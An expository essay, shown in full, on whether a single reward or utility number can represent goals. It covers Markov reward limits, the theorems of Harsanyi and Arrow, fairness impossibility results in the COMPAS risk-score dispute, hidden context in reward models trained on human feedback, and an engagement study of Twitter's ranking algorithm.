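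> u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount factor, which may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the preference also meets a fifth condition. Putting the same step in front of two futures must multiply the difference in their value by γ(t), whatever the futures are. The task with two rooms violates this condition. Pressing button 1 first makes button 2 the better continuation, and pressing button 2 first makes button 1 better, but a factor that is never negative cannot reverse an order.

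The theorem also depends on how preferences between policies are defined. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, regard this as one natural choice among several. They compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preference it stands for, so researchers have to state how rewards and preferences are connected.

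### Limits, worst cases and risk

A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to save its passengers time while keeping average energy use at or below a limit:

| Way of driving | Minutes saved | Energy use relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | +1 |
| Slow | 2 | 0 |
| Waiting | 0 | −1 |

Driving slow is better than driving fast because driving fast breaks the limit. But if the taxi waits half the time, driving fast for the other half saves 5 minutes on average and meets the limit, while driving slow saves only 1. Mixing each option with the same amount of waiting reverses the preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that limits of this kind fall outside their account of goals. Such limits can still be rational, since a firm with a yearly energy allowance has an ordinary reason to care about its average use.

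The best policy here is to drive fast half the time and wait the other half. No scalar reward can make this the only optimal policy, because some policy without randomness always scores at least as well. The firm could subtract 5 minutes for each unit of energy above the limit and add 5 for each unit below it. Fast and waiting would then both score 5, and slow would score 2. The mixture would be optimal, but so would always driving fast. At any other rate, either fast or waiting alone would score highest.

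In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an agent with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by combining the expected total of each reward. They prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as this rule, then a weighted sum of the several rewards does too. This is because each expected total is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A linear function that depends only on the values of several others must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

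| Goal for the expected totals | Number that ranks the policies | Markov reward with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum | The sum | Always exists |
| Highest value of the lowest total | The lowest total | Only if the same reward is lowest for every policy |
| Most thresholds met | How many the policy meets | None, if a threshold separates some policies |
| Highest second total, with the first above a limit | A score in two parts, as for "safety first" | None, unless the limit makes no difference or the two rewards agree |
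| Lexicographic order | None | None |

(The last row assumes that at least two of the rewards rank the policies differently but not in exactly opposite orders, and that neither treats all policies alike.) In three of the four rows without a general Markov reward, there is still a number that is easy to state. The obstacle is the training method, which Skalse and Abate suggest changing. If the number varies smoothly with the expected totals, an algorithm can adjust the policy directly to increase it.

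Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a Markov reward can make any given policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can assign a reward of 1 to each prescribed action and 0 to any other. Defenders of scalar reward can therefore argue that a reward only has to rank the right policy first, even if it ranks the others incorrectly. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the policy, which is usually what training is supposed to find. Training on a hard problem also rarely reaches the optimum, so the order of the imperfect policies matters.

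The claim in "Reward is enough" about attitudes to risk needs a similar qualification. Someone might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Scoring each total by its square root represents this preference, because the certain 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble scores 1.66 on average. But a reward of 5 then adds 2.24 to the score of an agent that has nothing and only 0.53 to the score of one that already has 20, so its value depends on earlier rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce a curve like the square root across all possible histories.

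Adding the running total to the state solves this problem. Abel and Ho point to recent work using similar methods that allows goals such as keeping a total within a range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) connects such methods to the fifth condition of Bowling and colleagues. However, adding the total makes the state larger, and Abel and colleagues warn that learning from whole histories becomes much harder as the histories grow longer.

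Adding information to the state cannot create a preference that the decision maker does not have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values cannot be compared. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent with separate objectives should hand a decision back to people when it is too uncertain which trade-off they want. This is practical when choosing a medical treatment, because a doctor can ask the patient, but a self-driving car may have to brake or swerve before anyone can answer.

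## Combining the objectives of people who disagree

Hospitals, courts and websites make decisions that affect many people. Even if a single number could represent each person's preferences perfectly, people would often prefer different options. Anyone who wants to optimise such a decision has to combine the objectives of the people it affects.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best argument for a single number in 1955. He considered a planner who chooses for a group when the results are uncertain, and he made three assumptions:

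- Each person's preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so the expected value of some utility function represents them.
- The planner's preferences also meet these conditions.
- If everyone finds two options equally good, so does the planner. If everyone finds x at least as good as y and somebody prefers x, the planner prefers x.

The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person:

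> W = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ

By the third assumption, the planner's expected utility depends only on the group members' expected utilities. All of these are linear functions of the probabilities of the outcomes, so the planner's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members', possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The reason is the same as in Skalse and Abate's result on Markov rewards.

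For example, suppose a town can afford a park, a library or a pool, and has three residents:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Sum if Cleo's utilities are tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 28 |
| Library | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Pool | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 31 |

Ana's 9 for the library means she is indifferent between the library for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the park and a 10% chance of the pool. With equal weights, the library wins.

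The theorem doesn't require equal weights or define what they would mean. Tripling Cleo's utilities leaves her preferences between gambles unchanged but makes the pool win. To decide which set of utilities to use for her, the planner has to judge how much the pool matters to Cleo compared with how much the park matters to Ana, and their choices between gambles don't reveal this. Giving everyone's worst option 0 and best option 10 is one such judgement, because it treats the step from worst to best as equally important for every resident, even if one of them hardly cares what the town builds.

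The second assumption is open to dispute. Suppose two patients equally need the only available kidney. With equal weights, the sum gives the same score to treating either patient as to tossing a coin between them. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both patients a chance. A planner who agrees violates independence, as did the hospital that judged each choice by the larger of two expected losses.

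Harsanyi's argument also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. If two neighbours are each sure of winning a lawsuit, both may prefer a trial to a settlement, but they cannot both be right. It is unclear why a planner should respect a shared preference that rests on conflicting beliefs.

### Arrow's theorem

A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 seems to contradict Harsanyi's. Arrow wanted a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. He also required that the group rank x above y if everyone does, that its ranking of x and y depend only on how each person ranks those two options (independence of irrelevant alternatives), and that no single person dictate the result. He proved that no rule meets all these requirements.

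Majority voting fails in the town above because the majority's preferences are not transitive. Ana and Cleo prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cleo prefer the pool to the park.

Arrow's rule can use only rankings, so it can't take into account that Ana finds the library almost as good as the park, while Ben finds the pool almost as bad as the park. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if the rule can use everyone's utilities, as long as it must give the same result when we triple Cleo's. If the rule can also compare utilities between people, it can add them up. The ranking of the park and the library then depends only on the residents' utilities for those two options, and the other requirements also hold.

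The two theorems are therefore compatible. Harsanyi's weights express the comparison between people that Arrow excluded, but neither theorem supplies that comparison.

### The case against a sole objective

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that developers should not reduce ethics to optimising one number. People hold different values and behave differently even when their values agree, so merging everyone into one utility is "impossible, unnecessary, and undesirable". They would prefer algorithms to imitate the law, with prohibitions, quick reactions to new problems, and judges who resolve conflicts case by case. They accept that a simple objective may be enough for a robot vacuum.

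Their first claim, that such a number cannot be objective, fits Harsanyi's theorem well, because the weights depend on somebody's judgement about how to compare people. Their second claim, that the number should not be the sole objective, conflicts with the theorem unless one of its assumptions is wrong. They challenge the assumption about individual preferences with a pair of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953:

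- Most people prefer $1 billion for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 billion, a 10% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $2 billion to an 11% chance of $1 billion.

No utilities fit both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 0.11 times the utility of $1 billion to be greater than 0.10 times the utility of $2 billion, and the second requires it to be smaller. People who choose this way violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence condition. (Kloumann and Tygert call it independence of irrelevant alternatives, but that is usually the name of Arrow's condition, which is different.)

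Allais's work matters for applying Harsanyi's theorem, even though Allais described how people do choose and the theorem concerns how a planner should choose. The planner has to learn people's utilities mainly from their choices. If no utilities fit those choices, the planner has no definite utilities to add up.

Kloumann and Tygert also point to a 1961 result by Willard James and Charles Stein. A statistician who estimates three or more unrelated averages can lower the expected total squared error by letting each estimate depend on the data for the others. Kloumann and Tygert regard this as bizarre and attribute it to adding the errors into a single total. The method is right for someone who cares only about the total, but it can increase the error for one of the averages. If each average belonged to a different person, some people could get worse estimates so that others got better ones,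 an exchange that Harsanyi's sum also allows.

People who disagree about how to weight objectives may still agree on a limit, which is an advantage of prohibitions that Harsanyi's theorem does not cover. But setting a limit also settles a trade-off. For example, a court that allows a risk score to label at most 20% of harmless defendants as dangerous must accept however many dangerous defendants the score then misses.

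### Error rates that cannot all be equal

No choice of weights can satisfy demands that are mathematically incompatible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves that some common demands on risk scores have this problem. Consider a score that labels defendants as high or low risk, and four quantities for each group of defendants:

- The base rate, p, is the share who reoffend.
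- The predictive value, PPV, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

Any three determine the fourth:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the numbers are:

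| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

A defendant who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second. If we made the false-positive rate 40% in both groups and left the miss rate at 40%, a defendant labelled high-risk would have a 60% chance of reoffending in the first group but only a 39% chance in the second. Weights can determine which of these inequalities we accept, but they cannot remove both.

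Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Suppose that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Suppose also that non-reoffenders have the same average score, x, in both groups, and reoffenders have the same average score, y. The average score in each group must equal its base rate, so

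> (1 − p)·x + p·y = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the result also applies to human judges, and that approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

### The COMPAS dispute

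In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the secret risk score described earlier, was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores from Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over the following two years, and counts every score above 4 out of 10 as high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
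| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides described the same score accurately but disagreed about which comparison matters. Chouldechova's identity shows that the company could not have equalised every measure.

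The identity does not make the whole gap inevitable. If both groups had a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4, these base rates would give false-positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap in the data is 21 points. Most of the difference arises because a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders score above the cut-off.

Chouldechova also works out whom the errors harm when high-risk defendants receive harsher penalties. Suppose a court sentences every high-risk defendant to 12 months and releases the rest. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants then serve an average of 5.4 months and white defendants 2.8. Among those who would reoffend, the averages are 8.6 and 6.3 months. The errors also harm the victims of reoffenders whom the score missed, and Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss costs between 2.6 and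 more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. If the authorities instead used the score to offer people help, a high-risk label would benefit them, and misses would harm the people who went without help.

Correcting one inequality can make another kind of error much more common. Chouldechova calculates that if black defendants had the same false-positive rate and predictive value as white defendants, the miss rate for black defendants would rise from 28% to about 70%. She suggests that it may be better in some cases to equalise the error rates and accept different predictive values. A court could do this by using a different cut-off for each group, but two defendants with the same score might then get different labels because of their race.

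Fisher and colleagues' study of how much COMPAS relies on race cannot settle the dispute, because the identity holds no matter which inputs a score uses. Better data might narrow the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing error raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and miss rates.

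A more serious problem is that the records show arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates could differ even if the true ones are the same.

### Reward models and conflicting judgements

Chatbot developers combine people's preferences when they train on human feedback. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

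> P(A is chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If 55% of people choose answer A over answer B, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the answers almost equally good or 55% of people insist on A and 45% insist on B. A chatbot trained only to maximise reward gives A every time, so in the second case 45% of people never get the answer they want.

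The usual penalty for departing from a reference version (see the section on weighted sums) makes the choice less one-sided. If the reference version gives A and B equally often, the chatbot gives A 55% of the time when the penalty strength β is 1, and 88% of the time when β is 0.1. At 55%, everyone has some chance of getting the answer they prefer. But the chatbot has no information about who prefers which answer, so it satisfies only 50.5% of requests on average, fewer than if it always gave A.

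Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, including who made the comparison and what standard they applied. They prove that the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

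Suppose there is a third answer, C. The 55% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B now gets the highest reward, about 0.53 more than A, even though 55% of people still prefer A to B. Adding an answer that nobody ranks first has reversed the order of the other two, which violates Arrow's independence condition. A developer can therefore affect the result by choosing which answers to compare.

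People can also affect the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives people who rate answers an incentive to lie.

Borda count also differs from average utility. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too wealthy to qualify for a grant for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2 units, but users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that omit it.

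If low-income students gained only 1 unit, the comparisons would be the same, but mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. The comparisons don't record how strongly people feel on a common scale, which is information that Arrow's rule also lacks. Fitting does rank answers by average utility when hidden context adds random variation that is independent and identically distributed across answers, except for some unusual distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not claim that average utility is always the better standard, since it could favour a small group with extreme preferences.

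### Training a model to represent disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates how likely each possible score is for an answer instead of giving the answer a single score. They tested it on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the reward model was given no information about which standard applied.

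The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. For pairs of answers to harmless prompts, they also measured how often the model gave the higher score to the answer people found more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
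| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the value that an answer has only a 1% chance of scoring below. The improvement came from using this score, because the distributional model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average instead. Pessimism suits dangerous requests, where a strong objection on one standard should count for a lot. In ordinary disagreements, it could let a small minority veto an answer that most people want.

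The method can also detect hidden context. In another version of the distributional model, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer who sees such a drop knows that the data conflict, and can look for the source before deciding how to resolve the conflict. The experiment combined two known standards, so it is only indirect evidence about people with conflicting values.

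### Engagement on Twitter

Clicks and replies are another source of preference data. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

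In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without being told which timeline each came from. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations of the ratings for the recent tweets.

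| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological timeline. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a poor measure of what users wanted from political content, much as medical costs were a poor measure of patients' need for care.

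Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, which contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's timeline. But most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Satisfying readers' stated preferences therefore did little for the opponents under attack. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, hostility fell greatly without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

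The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per user, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, so it cannot show lasting changes in attitude. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political groups.

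### Having to choose a trade-off

A developer might reply that all these systems have to make some trade-off. A court must detain or release each defendant, and a timeline must put one tweet first. If developers refuse to set weights, a cut-off or a fitted reward model will determine the trade-off anyway, perhaps without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to make the trade-off explicit.

The case for imposing the same trade-off on everyone is weaker when people can choose for themselves. A chatbot can ask students whether they want information about financial aid, and Twitter let users switch to the chronological timeline. Bail decisions leave less room for personal choice because mistakes harm other people. A public body has to set the trade-off for those decisions, and people can still dispute who should have a say in it.

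*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) describes a framework that lets stakeholders set weights on accuracy and eight measures of fairness. Most of the measures compare how a model treats two groups or similar people in different groups. The paper applies the framework to four data sets, including COMPAS, to show how the results change with the weights. Seeing these changes makes it easier for stakeholders to discuss their disagreement, but somebody still has to combine their weights.

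Averaging stakeholders' preferred weights gives them an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose three stakeholders want to give a fairness measure weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which average about 0.37. If the third claims to want 1, the average rises to 0.5, which is closer to the 0.6 that stakeholder actually wants. Using the median, 0.3, removes this incentive when there is only one weight to set, but it ignores how strongly each stakeholder feels.

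Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning with Competing Objectives and User Feedback*, propose revising the trade-off after deployment. Their method starts with a list of criteria and which of them are incompatible. It tries different combinations, records the complaints each produces, and settles on the combination with the lowest expected loss. With COMPAS, complaints might lead the developers to equalise the false-positive rates, which could produce new complaints about another criterion.

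This method still minimises a single number, the weighted total of complaints, and the developer has to decide in advance how much each kind of complaint counts. Awasthi and colleagues warn that a poor choice lets the loudest voices dominate, and they recommend that human experts review complaints. A defendant in jail may find it harder to complain than a company that sells risk scores, and people who don't know that an algorithm affected them cannot complain.
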